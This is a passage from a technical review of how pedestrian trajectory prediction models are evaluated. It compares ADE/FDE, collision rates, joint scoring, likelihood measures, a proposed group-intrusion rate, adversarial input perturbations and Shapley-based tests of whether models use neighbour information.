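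They then tested how a deliberate error affects the score by shifting every sample from several trained models by 1 or 10 centimetres and scoring them again. The best-of-20 errors changed very little or not at all. When 20 samples are spread around a person's likely path, a shift moves some of them away from the recording and others towards it, and the score is based on whichever is now the closest. A model could therefore place all its predictions 10 centimetres to one side without a visible effect on its score, even though a 1-centimetre difference in that score may determine which model ranks best in a paper.

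In their comparison, Trajectron++ had an ADE / FDE of 0.19 / 0.41 metres, and a later model, ExpertTraj, scored slightly better at 0.17 / 0.35. But Trajectron++ was far better when all the samples were evaluated, because ExpertTraj's samples formed a tight cluster that often missed the recorded path. Mohamed and colleagues argue that planning and collision avoidance require evaluating all the samples. They had an interest in arguing this, since their own model has the best score on the measure they propose and a mediocre ADE of 0.33, but the argument doesn't depend on their model.

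Finet and colleagues also doubt that rankings based on differences of a few centimetres are reliable, given the noise in the sensors. A careful comparison would train and sample each model several times with different random seeds and report how much the scores vary. If the scores vary by as much as the gap between two models, they don't show which model is better.

### Competing with a straight line

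The constant-velocity baseline is a useful check on any score because it shows how much of the task can be done without knowledge of other people. In Schöller and colleagues' comparison, it had lower average errors than all four published models. With a single prediction, its ADE was 0.39 metres, against 0.44 for RED and 0.45 for SR-LSTM. With 20 samples, it beat Social GAN narrowly and SoPhie by a wide margin (0.28 metres against 0.54).

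The result with 20 samples is less informative. The baseline's randomly turned lines fan out much like Kothari and Alahi's evenly spread guesses, so its good score is partly another example of best-of-20 scoring favouring a wide spread.

The result for single predictions depends heavily on one recording, HOTEL. The straight line has an ADE of 0.27 metres there and RED has 0.47, which accounts for most of the difference in the average. On ETH, UNIV and both ZARA recordings, the two are within 2 centimetres of each other. Schöller and colleagues found that networks trained on the other recordings did worse on HOTEL because they had learned that people tend to walk left or right in the recording's coordinates, whereas most people in HOTEL walk up or down.

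Giving the networks displacements instead of positions and randomly rotating the training paths removed this bias. RED then scored 0.41 / 0.86. With only the person's last step as input, it scored 0.40 / 0.84, practically a tie with the straight line. These results suggest that the networks had learned almost nothing useful beyond continuing the last step, which supports claims about social behaviour no better than losing to the straight line would.

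Schöller and colleagues also trained RED with different information about other people. Its ADE was 0.41 metres with none, 0.45 metres with the past positions of the twelve nearest people, and 0.44 metres with those people's true future positions, which no real predictor could have. A simpler network gave similar results, and in one example it predicted a path into people who were standing still, even though its input included their future positions.

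Schöller and colleagues suggest that interactions may be too hard to predict, or that their average effect on people's paths may be small. Another possible explanation is that these networks weren't suited to using information about neighbours, since they received the coordinates as one long list. The conclusion that interactions matter less than people think is reasonable for the average error on these recordings, but it would be a mistake to apply it to the moments when somebody meets a couple.

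### Replies to the straight line

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from scenes in which people react to each other. *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* classifies scenes by the motion of one chosen pedestrian. A scene is static if that pedestrian hardly moves, and linear if a Kalman filter, which smooths the observed track and extends it at a steady velocity, predicts the endpoint well enough. The remaining scenes are interacting or non-interacting, depending on whether other people affect the pedestrian's path. On the interacting scenes, with a single prediction, the Kalman filter had an ADE / FDE of 0.87 / 1.69 metres, while the learned models ranged from 0.53 / 1.14 to 0.62 / 1.30.

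This margin is large, but the sorting produces some of it. A scene can count as interacting only if the Kalman filter failed on it, so the filter was bound to do badly on those scenes. The learned models' errors did not affect the selection.

The margin also doesn't show that the models learned social behaviour. An LSTM with no information about other people had an ADE of 0.60 metres and an FDE of 1.30 metres on the same scenes, so most of the improvement over the Kalman filter came from recognising how people turn and change speed. Adding information about neighbours lowered ADE by at most another 7 centimetres, and several designs that used it did no better than 0.60. The distance errors are also a poor guide to which design avoids people best. Two of them have the same ADE of 0.56 metres, but one collides in 5.4% of cases and the other in 9.0%.

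The later paper *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that constant-velocity prediction was a reasonable approximation for most walking and standing pedestrians, and the most accurate method in some scenes. The approximation was less accurate when people changed how they were moving. Those cases matter most for a vehicle, for example when someone standing at the kerb steps into the road.

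### How easy cases dilute the hard ones

All of these results reflect the fact that most people in the recordings walk in nearly straight lines most of the time. Schöller and colleagues report that most of the true paths involve no obvious reaction to anyone else, and Makansi and colleagues describe interactions as "typically sparse and short in duration", but sometimes crucial. An average over all paths therefore mainly measures how well a model predicts ordinary walking.

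Suppose a test set has 1,000 paths, and in 20 of them a lone walker is heading for the gap between a couple. Model A predicts a polite detour in all 20 cases, with an ADE of 0.20 metres. Model B sends every one of the 20 walkers between the partners, with an ADE of 0.50. On the other 980 paths, both models have an ADE of 0.40. The averages are

$$\frac{980\times0.40+20\times0.20}{1000}=0.396 \qquad\qquad \frac{980\times0.40+20\times0.50}{1000}=0.402$$

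Rounded to centimetres, as in most papers, both models score 0.40. If Model B were 1 centimetre more accurate on the 980 ordinary paths, its average would fall to 0.392, lower than Model A's, even though it gets every couple wrong. A researcher who keeps whichever changes lower the average would then choose Model B.

The 2% in this example is a guess, because nobody has counted how often outsiders in ETH/UCY are on course to walk through a group. The intrusions alone would move the average by a centimetre or more only if the share were above 3%.

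Dilution also happens within a single path. The walker is level with the couple for only one or two of the twelve steps, yet ADE weights all twelve equally. The slow but polite prediction in the opening table builds up its error while the couple are several metres away, so it scores as badly as the one that cuts between them.

Dilution probably explains why models can reach leading scores without using information about neighbours. Makansi and colleagues found this on ETH/UCY, the Stanford Drone Dataset and nuScenes, a large collection of recordings for automated driving. A recent example is *ViTE* (2025), which presents a predictor with strong average results but reports failures in highly interactive scenes and in scenes where pedestrians converge.

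Reporting interacting scenes separately, as TrajNet++ does, removes much of the dilution but may not be enough for groups. The benchmark's "group" category covers scenes where the chosen pedestrian walks alongside a companion, so it tests group cohesion. Scenes where someone walks around a couple would fall under collision avoidance or "other interactions". These rare cases would again be diluted by many encounters between single people, though in an average over fewer scenes.

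### The case for ADE and FDE

Despite these faults, the field still relies on ADE and FDE, which have real advantages. Both are in metres, take only a few lines of code to calculate, and require only recorded positions. Nobody has to label groups, decide how wide a group's space is, or choose the distance at which two people count as colliding. Researchers disagree about all of these, so a table of intrusion rates from different papers would be hard to interpret.

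Using the same error metrics on the same recordings also lets researchers compare models across years of work. Finet and colleagues count this in favour of the old datasets, although they think it also limits the conclusions. The comparisons are less exact than they look. Constant-velocity prediction involves no training or randomness, so it should score the same in every paper. Yet its ADE / FDE is 0.39 / 0.83 metres in Schöller and colleagues' table and about 0.56 / 1.24 in Kothari and Alahi's. Most of the difference in ADE comes from the ETH recording, where it is 0.58 in the first paper and 1.1 in the second. The shorter tracks that Schöller and colleagues included probably explain part of this, and the two teams may also have prepared the recordings differently. Researchers should therefore compare a new model with a constant-velocity prediction that they have scored themselves on the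 same data.

ADE and FDE also reveal gross errors. Schöller and colleagues' plain LSTM had an ADE / FDE of 2.91 / 6.07 metres on HOTEL, compared with 0.27 / 0.51 for the straight line. A robot that expected people to be six metres from where they ended up would be dangerous, even if the predicted paths looked socially acceptable. This kind of failure led to the discovery that the networks had learned a preferred walking direction.

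Measures of social behaviour can mislead just as badly when used alone. On the interacting scenes of TrajNet++, the social force model had no collisions, but its ADE of 0.89 metres was worse than every learned model's and slightly worse than the Kalman filter's. A model that predicted a five-metre detour around every couple would never intrude on one, but its predictions would be useless to a robot. Finet and colleagues suggest that a prediction that keeps groups together but misses the recorded path may be preferable to a more accurate one that breaks them up, which is sensible if the miss is small. They call minADE and minFDE "useful but insufficient", and the examples here support that description.

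The reported ADE scores do not rule out intrusions, though a low enough error in a single prediction could. The recorded walker is 1.0 metre from the middle of the gap when level with the couple, and anyone passing between the partners is within 0.4 metres of it. If the predicted detour has the same shape as the recorded one but is too narrow, it can pass between them only if its ADE is at least 0.30 metres, so a single prediction with a smaller error would have to go round. But the single predictions in Schöller and colleagues' study have an average ADE of about 0.4 metres, even though most of the paths are easy. The scores of 0.2 metres and below are for the best of 20 samples and do not limit where the other 19 go.

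## Adding measures and tests that register social failures

Whether a predicted path is socially acceptable depends on where other people are, so a measure of social failure has to compare the positions of at least two people. The simplest measures count collisions.

### Collisions with predicted and recorded neighbours

*Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* introduced two collision rates with the TrajNet++ benchmark. Each scene has one primary pedestrian $i$, whose predicted path is evaluated, and neighbours $j$. The number of scenes is $M$, and the collision distance is $\delta$. The bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

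$$\text{Col-I}=\frac1M\sum_{i}\Big[\min_{t,\,j}\lVert\hat p_i^t-\hat p_j^t\rVert<\delta\Big]\qquad\qquad \text{Col-II}=\frac1M\sum_{i}\Big[\min_{t,\,j}\lVert\hat p_i^t-p_j^t\rVert<\delta\Big]$$

Col-I checks the primary pedestrian's predicted path against the neighbours' predicted paths, and Col-II checks it against the paths the neighbours really took.

Suppose two people meet head-on in a corridor. Each steps half a metre to their own right, and they pass. If a model predicts that one of them steps half a metre to the left instead, that person's predicted path is 1 metre off, and the two now meet on the same side of the corridor. The table treats each person as the primary pedestrian in turn.

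| Prediction | Mean error (m) | Col-I | Col-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both step right, as recorded | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Both step left | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| One steps right, the other left | 0.5 | 100% | 50% |

If both people step left, they pass each other just as well, but Col-II counts two collisions because each predicted path runs into the other person's recorded path. Col-I has the opposite weakness, since it's zero for any forecast in which nobody collides, however far that forecast is from what people did.

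The benchmark's results on real interacting scenes show both effects. Every figure is for a single prediction per person. ORCA, a hand-written algorithm common in crowd simulation, chooses velocities that avoid collisions.

| Predictor | ADE (m) | Col-I | Col-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without neighbours | 0.60 | 13.6% | 14.8% |
| LSTM with Social GAN's pooling | 0.57 | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| PECNet | 0.57 | 15.0% | 14.3% |
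| LSTM with Social LSTM's grid | 0.53 | 6.7% | 13.5% |
| LSTM with a grid of relative velocities | 0.56 | 5.4% | 13.0% |
| ORCA | 0.68 | 0% | 15.0% |
| Social force model | 0.89 | 0% | 13.1% |

Col-I changes the ranking a good deal. PECNet is among the more accurate models here, but its predicted pedestrians collide more often than those of an LSTM with no information about neighbours. Col-II differs little between models. Even the two hand-written models, which never predict a collision, produce paths that collide with the recorded neighbours about as often as the other models' paths do, presumably because those neighbours didn't go where the models predicted.

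The mismatch between accuracy and collisions is even greater on simulated scenes, where three designs had the same ADE (0.27 metres) and FDE (0.52 metres) but Col-I rates of 6.4%, 8.1% and 11.7%.

Changing the training loss can also lower the collision rate without a new architecture. The usual loss covers everyone in a scene, including many neighbours who stand still or walk straight. When the TrajNet++ team penalised errors only for the primary pedestrian, who is usually interacting with someone, Col-I on real scenes fell from 7.4% to 5.4% and ADE fell from 0.59 to 0.56 metres.

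Collision rates from different papers are rarely comparable. *Joint Metrics Matter* (Weng, Hoshino and colleagues, 2023) treats a person as a disc with a radius of 0.1 metres, so two people collide when their centres come within 0.2 metres. *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (Alia, Chraibi and Seyfried, 2025) uses a radius of 0.2 metres, which makes the collision distance 0.4 metres. Both papers cite the TrajNet++ paper for their choice.

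The denominators differ even more. Suppose one pair among ten people comes too close at one of twelve time steps. Weng and colleagues count people, so the rate is 2 in 10, or 20%. *VISTA* (da Silva Martins, Aldea and Le Hégarat-Mascle, 2025), which presents a transformer that predicts each person's destination first, counts every pair at every time step, so the rate for the same forecast is 1 in 540, or 0.19%.

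One approach is to set the collision distance at the largest value for which the recorded people never collide. This is a sensible precaution in a dense crowd, but the definition of a collision then varies by dataset. A fixed distance, reported with the recorded people's own collision rate, would be easier to interpret.

### Scoring the whole scene at once

When a model draws several samples, it can also get credit for a future it never predicted. Suppose it draws two samples for the same two people in the corridor. In one, it correctly predicts that the first person steps right but wrongly predicts that the second steps left. In the other, its prediction is correct for the second person and wrong for the first. Marginal scoring picks the best sample for each person separately, so it reports an error of 0 even though the two people collide in both samples.

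Joint scoring picks one sample for the whole scene. The only change to the formula is that the minimum comes before the average over people. For a scene with $M$ people and $N$ samples,

$$\text{joint ADE}=\min_{n=1,\dots,N}\;\frac{1}{MT}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p_i^{t,n}-p_i^t\rVert$$

and the joint FDE uses the last step alone. (Weng and colleagues print these equations with squared distances, though their results are in metres.) In the corridor, each sample has errors of 0 and 1 metre, so the joint score is 0.5 metres.

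Vehicle forecasting researchers were already using joint scores, and the Waymo challenge reports them, but Weng and colleagues found few if any pedestrian papers that used them. They re-evaluated seven published models on ETH/UCY and tested two of their own, which they made by adding a joint term to the training loss of AgentFormer and of View Vertically, a model that predicts a few waypoints and fills in the rest of the path.

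| Model | Marginal ADE (m) | Joint ADE (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoNet | 0.22 | 0.43 | 9.2% |
| AgentFormer | 0.23 | 0.38 | 6.3% |
| Joint AgentFormer | 0.25 | 0.36 | 5.4% |
| Y-Net | 0.26 | 0.48 | 11.1% |
| View Vertically | 0.27 | 0.41 | 7.7% |
| Joint View Vertically | 0.29 | 0.39 | 8.8% |
| PECNet | 0.30 | 0.47 | 9.2% |
| Trajectron++ | 0.32 | 0.45 | 11.3% |
| Social GAN | 0.53 | 0.59 | 7.1% |
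| Recorded pedestrians | – | – | 0.5% |

MemoNet, which predicts from similar past cases stored in memory, drops from first place to fifth. Social GAN comes last on both errors but has the third-lowest collision rate. Weng and colleagues write that joint errors are about twice as large for all methods. This is true of MemoNet, but Social GAN's joint ADE is only 12% higher than its marginal ADE.

The Trajectron++ row gives a corrected score. Many papers still quote the original best-of-20 score on ETH/UCY, 0.2 / 0.4 metres, but Weng and colleagues found that a data-snooping bug had made the original scores too good. After they fixed the bug and retrained the model, it scored 0.32 / 0.55 metres.

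Joint scoring should also discourage unlikely predictions. With 20 samples and $M$ people, marginal scoring in effect allows $20^M$ combinations, so a model's score suffers little if some samples show unlikely behaviour. AgentFormer often predicts that a stationary person will suddenly walk off, although only about 5.5% of the pedestrians in ETH/UCY do so. Joint AgentFormer, which is scored on 20 samples of the whole scene, predicts this less often.

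The number of people in a scene strongly affects a joint score. ETH averages 1.4 people per sequence, so AgentFormer's joint and marginal ADE are nearly the same there (0.48 and 0.45 metres). UNIV averages 25.7, and a single sample has to fit all of them, including people at opposite ends of the square who never meet. AgentFormer's joint ADE there is 0.62 metres, compared with a marginal ADE of 0.25 metres. A joint score for a crowd therefore partly measures how hard it is to predict many independent choices at once.

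A low joint error also doesn't rule out collisions. In the corridor, a model whose samples all collide has a joint error of 0.5 metres, while a model that always predicts both people stepping left has an error of 1 metre and no collisions. Weng and colleagues therefore also report the collision rate of the best joint sample:

$$\text{CR}_{\text{joint}}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[\text{person } i \text{ collides in sample } n^*\Big]\qquad n^*=\text{the sample with the lowest joint ADE}$$

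They describe the best sample's collision rate as an optimistic estimate. They expected it to be lower than the mean rate over all samples, because the best sample is closest to the paths people took, and people seldom collide.

It is hard to tell from the paper whether that expectation held, because the results table gives two collision rates per model and its title and header name them in opposite orders. The rates above are the smaller of the two, which other tables in the paper identify as the mean over all samples. If that is right, the best joint sample collides more often than the average sample, contrary to the expectation. The ambiguity also matters for the main claim, because joint training lowered AgentFormer's smaller rate from 6.3% to 5.4% but raised the larger one from 14.8% to 15.9%.

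Joint ADE and collision rate are related, but one can improve without the other, so both need to be measured. Weng and colleagues conclude that training for joint accuracy naturally reduces collisions, but their Joint View Vertically model has a better joint ADE than the original and a worse collision rate. In one ablation, training AgentFormer on the joint term without the marginal one gave the lowest collision rate of all (5.1%) but didn't improve joint ADE.

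### Scoring all the samples

Other measures take all of a model's samples into account, including those that best-of-20 scoring discards. The easiest to interpret is the area under the curve, which Linhui Li and colleagues proposed in 2024 and Da Silva Martins and colleagues use for VISTA. It asks how large the best error would be, on average, if one kept only $K$ of the samples at random, and adds up the answers for every $K$. With $N$ samples sorted by error from the smallest, $e_{(1)}$, to the largest, $e_{(N)}$,

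$$E_K=\sum_{j=1}^{N-K+1}\frac{\binom{N-j}{K-1}}{\binom{N}{K}}\,e_{(j)}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{AUC}=\sum_{K=1}^{N}E_K$$

The fraction is the chance that sample $j$ is the best of the $K$ kept samples. $E_1$ is the mean error and $E_N$ is the usual best-of-$N$ error.

In the earlier example, one model sends 19 of its 20 samples straight between a couple, each with an error of 0.5 metres, and gets the other sample exactly right. A second model sends all 20 around the couple, each with an error of 0.1 metres. Best-of-20 scoring ranks the first model higher, but the area under its best-of-k error curve is 4.75 metres, compared with 2.0 for the second.

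The area measure can also rank real models differently from best-of-20 ADE. On a set of dense-crowd recordings from Lyon, Da Silva Martins and colleagues found that MART, another transformer, had a slightly better best-of-20 ADE than VISTA (0.17 metres against 0.18). VISTA had a smaller area (5.59 against 5.65) and a lower collision rate by their definition (0.03% against 2.14%). Y-Net had a mean ADE of 8.74 metres over all its samples and an area of 118, although its best-of-20 ADE was only 0.50 metres.

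The area still depends on the distance to one recorded path, so, as with ADE, a prediction that cuts through a group can score better than one that goes around it. If the recorded walker passed the couple on the right, 20 samples that pass between the two people have half the area of 20 polite detours on the left.

A likelihood measure instead treats the samples as a probability distribution and asks how probable it made the position where the person really was. The usual method, kernel density estimation, places a small bump $k_h$ of width $h$ on every sample and adds the bumps together:

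$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac{1}{MT}\sum_{i,t}\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}k_h\big(p_i^t-\hat p_i^{t,n}\big)\Big)$$

The kernel density estimate negative log-likelihood (KDE-NLL) turns a model's sampled positions into a probability distribution by placing a smooth bump, called a kernel, on each one. It then scores the probability density at the pedestrian's true position, with lower values being better. A model scores badly if it puts little probability where people go, even if one sample lands there. Mohamed and colleagues object that the result depends on the shape of the kernel, especially with few samples.

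They propose the average Mahalanobis distance (AMD), which measures how many standard deviations the recorded position is from the centre of the samples. They fit a mixture of Gaussians to the samples at each step, with overall mean $\hat\mu$, and compute

$$\mathrm{AMD}=\frac{1}{MT}\sum_{i,t}\sqrt{(\hat\mu_i^t-p_i^t)^\top\,\hat G_i^t\,(\hat\mu_i^t-p_i^t)}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{AMV}=\frac{1}{MT}\sum_{i,t}\lambda_{\max}\big(\hat\Sigma_i^t\big)$$

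Here $\hat G$ is a weighted average of the components' inverse covariances. A model could get a low AMD by scattering its samples widely, so they add the average maximum eigenvalue (AMV), the variance of the samples in the direction of greatest spread. A good model should have low values of both.

These two measures reverse some rankings. ExpertTraj leads on best-of-20 ADE, but its AMD is 38 (over three of the five recordings), against 1.8 for Trajectron++ and 2.5 for Social GAN. On HOTEL, its samples have a standard deviation of only about 5 centimetres, and the recorded position is on average 21 standard deviations from their centre. Trajectron++ ranks first on the likelihood measure, with Social GAN ahead of Social-STGCNN. On AMD, Mohamed and colleagues' own model ranks first, and Social-STGCNN is narrowly ahead of Social GAN.

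AMD has a serious flaw when people can pass on either side. Suppose a model correctly sends half its samples one metre to the left of a couple's midpoint and the other half one metre to the right, with a sideways standard deviation of 0.1 metres on each side. The overall mean lies between the partners, one metre from the recorded walker, and dividing that distance by 0.1 gives an AMD of 10. A vague model that centres a single cluster of samples on the gap, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, has an AMD of 1. The AMV is about 1 square metre for both, so the two measures together favour the model whose most likely route is through the gap.

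The likelihood measure ranks these two models correctly, because the first puts about eight times as much probability density where the walker went. It would be the better choice for encounters with groups, provided everyone uses the same bump and enough samples.

Neither measure detects the mismatch in the corridor, since each scores one person at a time. A model that always pairs right with right and left with left gives each person the same distribution as one that always pairs right with left, so both have the same likelihood. Weng and colleagues write that the likelihood captures joint performance because it averages over everyone in the scene, but that average is the same for both models.

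### Counting paths through groups

A path midway between partners who walk 0.8 metres apart clears each of them by 0.4 metres, so collision rates don't register it. Weng and colleagues count a collision at 0.2 metres, and Alia and colleagues count only distances below 0.4 metres. A larger threshold would not solve the problem. At 0.5 metres, the rate would still miss a path through a couple who walk 1.2 metres apart, and at anything above 0.8 metres, the partners in the first example would count as colliding with each other.

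*Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* illustrates this failure with a pedestrian approaching a pair. The LSTM with Social LSTM's grid predicts a path between the two, which the paper describes as behaviour one wouldn't expect in a crowd. The LSTM with relative velocities predicts a path around them. The model that predicts a path through the pair has the lowest ADE in the benchmark table, and only one learned model there has a lower Col-I.

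A group-intrusion rate would count these cases directly. It is computed over a set $E$ of encounters, each with one outsider and one labelled group. A natural choice for $E$ is every encounter in which the outsider would cross the group if everybody kept walking straight. This excludes groups that nobody approached and gives the constant-velocity baseline a rate of 100% by construction.

For a couple at positions $a$ and $b$ and an outsider at $o$, the check has to cover the time between steps. Let each person move in a straight line from step $t$ to step $t+1$, with $s$ running from 0 to 1, and compute

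$$c(s)=\big(o(s)-a(s)\big)\times\big(b(s)-a(s)\big)\qquad\qquad u(s)=\frac{\big(o(s)-a(s)\big)\cdot\big(b(s)-a(s)\big)}{\lVert b(s)-a(s)\rVert^2}$$

The quantity $c$ is zero when the outsider is on the line through both partners, and $u$ gives the outsider's position along that line, from 0 at one partner to 1 at the other. The outsider intrudes if $c(s)=0$ and $0<u(s)<1$ at some moment $s$.

For example, suppose a couple 0.8 metres apart and an outsider approach each other head-on, each person walking at 1.3 metres per second. The outsider is 0.52 metres in front of the couple at the sixth predicted step and 0.52 metres behind them at the seventh. Both positions are outside the circle of radius 0.4 metres around the couple. But $c$ changes sign between the two steps, and $u$ is 0.5 when $c$ reaches zero, so the outsider has walked exactly midway between the two people. For larger groups,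 the same check applies to each edge of the convex hull.

The rate is the share of all samples that intrude, so a model can't hide 19 bad samples behind a good one:

$$\text{group-intrusion rate}=\frac{1}{|E|\,N}\sum_{e\in E}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\text{the outsider intrudes in sample } n \text{ of encounter } e\big]$$

As with Col-I and Col-II, one can use either the group's predicted positions, to test whether the forecast makes sense as a whole, or its recorded positions, to prevent a model from scoring well by moving the group out of the way.

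The target is the human rate, which isn't zero. Albeaik and colleagues' counts give a rate of about 2% without the cases they excused, but the counts include groups that nobody was heading for. In Terwilliger and colleagues' hallway study, 6 of 51 students (12%) walked between two women facing each other. The fairest comparison is to run the same check on the model's predictions and the recorded paths from the same encounters. If people intrude in 5% of encounters and a model in 10%, detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 430 encounters, treating the two rates as independent. The 609 encounters from Osaka might be enough, depending on how many qualify.

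Predictions with absurdly wide detours would score 0%, so the ADE for the same encounters should be reported alongside the rate. The rate also needs a rule for partners walking in single file. Otherwise, someone who crosses the path between them, two metres behind one and two metres ahead of the other, would count as an intruder.

No published predictor appears to report such a rate. The papers on Social GAN, SGANv2, GP-Graph, Joint AgentFormer and VISTA report distance errors and show selected scenes, and most also report collision rates. The check takes only a few lines of code, so the obstacle is more likely the shortage of labelled encounters.

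### Training against collisions

A measure of social failure can also become part of the training loss. Alia and colleagues did this with Social LSTM, adding a penalty $\mathrm{CP}$ to the usual distance error:

$$L=\mathrm{ADE}+\lambda\,\mathrm{CP}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{CP}=\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\;\sum_{j:\;d_{ij}^t<2\bar R}\Big(1-\frac{d_{ij}^t}{2\bar R}\Big)$$

Here $d_{ij}^t$ is the predicted distance between two people and $\bar R$ is the radius of the disc each person occupies. The penalty grows from 0, when the two discs just touch, to 1, when their centres coincide. In a packed crowd people stand less than 0.4 metres apart, so the program estimates $\bar R$ for each scene from pairs who are that close.

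The model was trained and tested on 5,195 tracks filmed from above at a light festival in Lyon in 2022, at densities from 0.2 to 2.2 people per square metre. It takes three seconds of a track as input and predicts the next four. There is one version for each density and one for all of them together.

| Crowd density | ADE without penalty (m) | ADE with penalty (m) | Collisions without penalty | Collisions with penalty |
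|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.46 | 40.6% | 22.9% |
| Medium | 0.35 | 0.32 | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| High | 0.24 | 0.24 | 33.8% | 25.5% |
| Very high | 0.26 | 0.24 | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Mixed | 0.26 | 0.25 | 39.3% | 29.9% |

The penalty lowered ADE in all five cases, by about 5% on average. It reduced collisions by an average of 31%. This figure appears in the abstract as "up to" 31%, but the largest reduction was 58%, at medium density.

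Reducing collisions can make predictions less accurate. Alia and colleagues chose the weight $\lambda$ to reduce collisions as far as possible without raising ADE or FDE, and they note that heavier weights usually reduce collisions further but worsen accuracy. An earlier version of the idea, with a fixed radius and a penalty based on time to collision, cut collisions in the mixed crowd to 26.1% but raised ADE from 0.26 to 0.29 metres. Some of the test sets are also small. The low-density set has 96 tracks, and collisions there fell from 39 to 22.

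At medium density, Social GAN has an ADE of 0.29 metres and a collision rate of 32.8%, while the model with the penalty has an ADE of 0.32 metres and a collision rate of 12.3%. The model with the penalty would probably be better for a robot, though a results table sorted by ADE would rank it below Social GAN.

Results at very high densities are difficult to judge. The training penalty shrinks the discs to suit the crowd, but the evaluation keeps a fixed collision distance of 0.4 metres. The recorded people must therefore "collide" as well, and without their collision rate we cannot tell how much of the remaining 47.4% is due to the model.

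The penalty does not stop a predicted path from passing between the two people in a couple. Since $2\bar R$ never exceeds 0.4 metres, a path midway between partners 0.8 metres apart incurs no penalty. A similar penalty for crossing the line between two partners would be easy to write but would need group labels during training.

### Choosing scenes where people interact

Better measures help little if the test scenes contain few interactions. TrajNet++ therefore leaves out scenes in which the primary pedestrian stands still and uses mostly scenes classed as interacting. It divides these into four types: the primary pedestrian follows someone, avoids someone coming the other way, walks beside a companion, or has someone ahead in a situation the first three types don't cover.

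Weng and colleagues sorted the pedestrians in ETH/UCY in a similar way and allowed one person to belong to several categories. By their rules, 44% move in parallel with someone, 61% come close to someone going in a different direction, and 3% follow or lead. Joint training reduced AgentFormer's collision rate from 10.3% to 8.4% for parallel movement, from 20.1% to 18.0% for avoidance, and from 12.4% to 10.3% for leading and following. These are relative reductions of 18%, 10% and 17%, smaller than the 23%, 19% and 24% reported in the paper's text.

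The recorded pedestrians in the avoidance category collide in 1.1% of cases, so even the improved model's predictions collide about 16 times as often. Much of this gap disappears in the overall rates because they average over five recordings, three of which have fewer than four people per sequence.

Neither set of categories separates pedestrians who encounter a group from those who encounter a single person. The encounters used to calculate a group-intrusion rate would make a useful extra category, and a benchmark could also report collisions, likelihood and ADE for them.

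### Disturbing the input

A model may avoid collisions on recorded tracks yet fail when the same tracks are slightly different. Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, searched for such failures deliberately. They picked one person, left everybody else's track alone, and looked for a small change to that person's observed positions that would make the model predict a collision. Write $R$ for the changes, $X$ for the original tracks and $f$ for the predictor. The search succeeds if

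$$\hat Y=f(X^1+R,\,X^2,\dots,X^n)\quad\text{with}\quad \lVert R^t\rVert\le 0.2\text{ m for every } t\quad\text{and}\quad \lVert\hat Y_t^{\,j}-\hat Y_t^{\,1}\rVert<\gamma\;\text{ for some } j,t$$

where $\gamma$ is the collision distance. The program computes how each input position affects the predicted distances, adjusts the track accordingly, and repeats this up to 100 times. Aiming for the neighbour who is closest at the start may not lead to the smallest change, so the program gives every neighbour and time step a weight and gradually concentrates on the most promising target.

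Saadatnejad and colleagues searched for small changes to observed tracks that would make six models, including Social LSTM, Social GAN, Social-STGCNN and PECNet, predict collisions. In one example, Social LSTM predicted sensible paths from the original tracks but a collision after changes of less than 5 centimetres. They report that changes found for one model often caused failures in others, and that the models depended too heavily on the last observed positions. Training on the altered tracks improved collision avoidance.

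The limit of 0.2 metres comes from the typical error of systems that locate people in video, but shifts this small can move a prediction by several metres. A person walking at 1.3 metres per second covers 0.52 metres per time step. If the last observed position moves 5 centimetres to one side and the one before it moves 5 centimetres to the other, extending the last step for twelve more steps ends 1.25 metres from the original line. With shifts of the full 0.2 metres, the difference is 5 metres. Even the constant-velocity baseline, which extends the last step in this way, would be easy to steer into somebody.

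This makes the size of the change a poor guide to how fragile a model's social behaviour is, although a predictor that had learned to avoid collisions should still bend the path around the neighbour whichever way the person seems to be heading. The search also finds the worst case, while a real sensor makes errors in no particular direction. Saadatnejad and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing with realistic sensor noise next.

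Weng and colleagues discussed this result two years later. They suspected that the models' architectures could represent interactions well enough and that the marginal loss was the problem, so they added a joint term. The drop in AgentFormer's mean collision rate gives this explanation some support, but they did not repeat the search on the retrained model, so whether that model is harder to fool is unknown.

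The same method could test group avoidance. The program would search for the smallest change that sends an outsider's path across the line between two partners, rather than into a collision.

### Removing the neighbours

Makansi and colleagues tested whether models use information about neighbours at all. A simple test, deleting one neighbour and checking whether the prediction gets worse, can fail with a couple. Suppose a model predicts a detour if either partner is present, and its error is 0.1 metres with one partner or both and 0.5 metres with neither. Deleting just one partner doesn't change the error, so each would seem irrelevant.

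They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players, which averages over all combinations. Write $v(S)$ for the model's accuracy when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present, and $n$ for the number of inputs. The contribution of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\Big(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\Big)$$

Suppose the two partners in the example are the only inputs. Adding either one to an empty scene reduces the error by 0.4 metres, and then adding the other reduces it no further. Each partner's average contribution is therefore 0.2 metres, so together they get credit for the full 0.4-metre reduction.

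The program removes a neighbour by cutting that person's connection to the person being predicted. It removes the predicted person's own past by substituting a stationary track. The social interaction score for a dataset is the contribution of the most influential neighbour in each scene, averaged over scenes. Taking the largest contribution favours the models, since random variation alone would tend to push it above zero. Even so, Trajectron++ and PECNet gained almost nothing from neighbours on the usual pedestrian datasets.

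The collision rates fit this finding. On TrajNet++, PECNet collides more often than an LSTM without neighbours. A design that sums the neighbours' information, as Trajectron++'s predecessor does, has a collision rate of 13.9%, about the same as that LSTM's 13.6%. In Weng and colleagues' comparison, Trajectron++ has the highest mean collision rate of the nine models. But some designs on TrajNet++ more than halve the LSTM's rate, so it would be wrong to extend the finding to every model with an interaction module.

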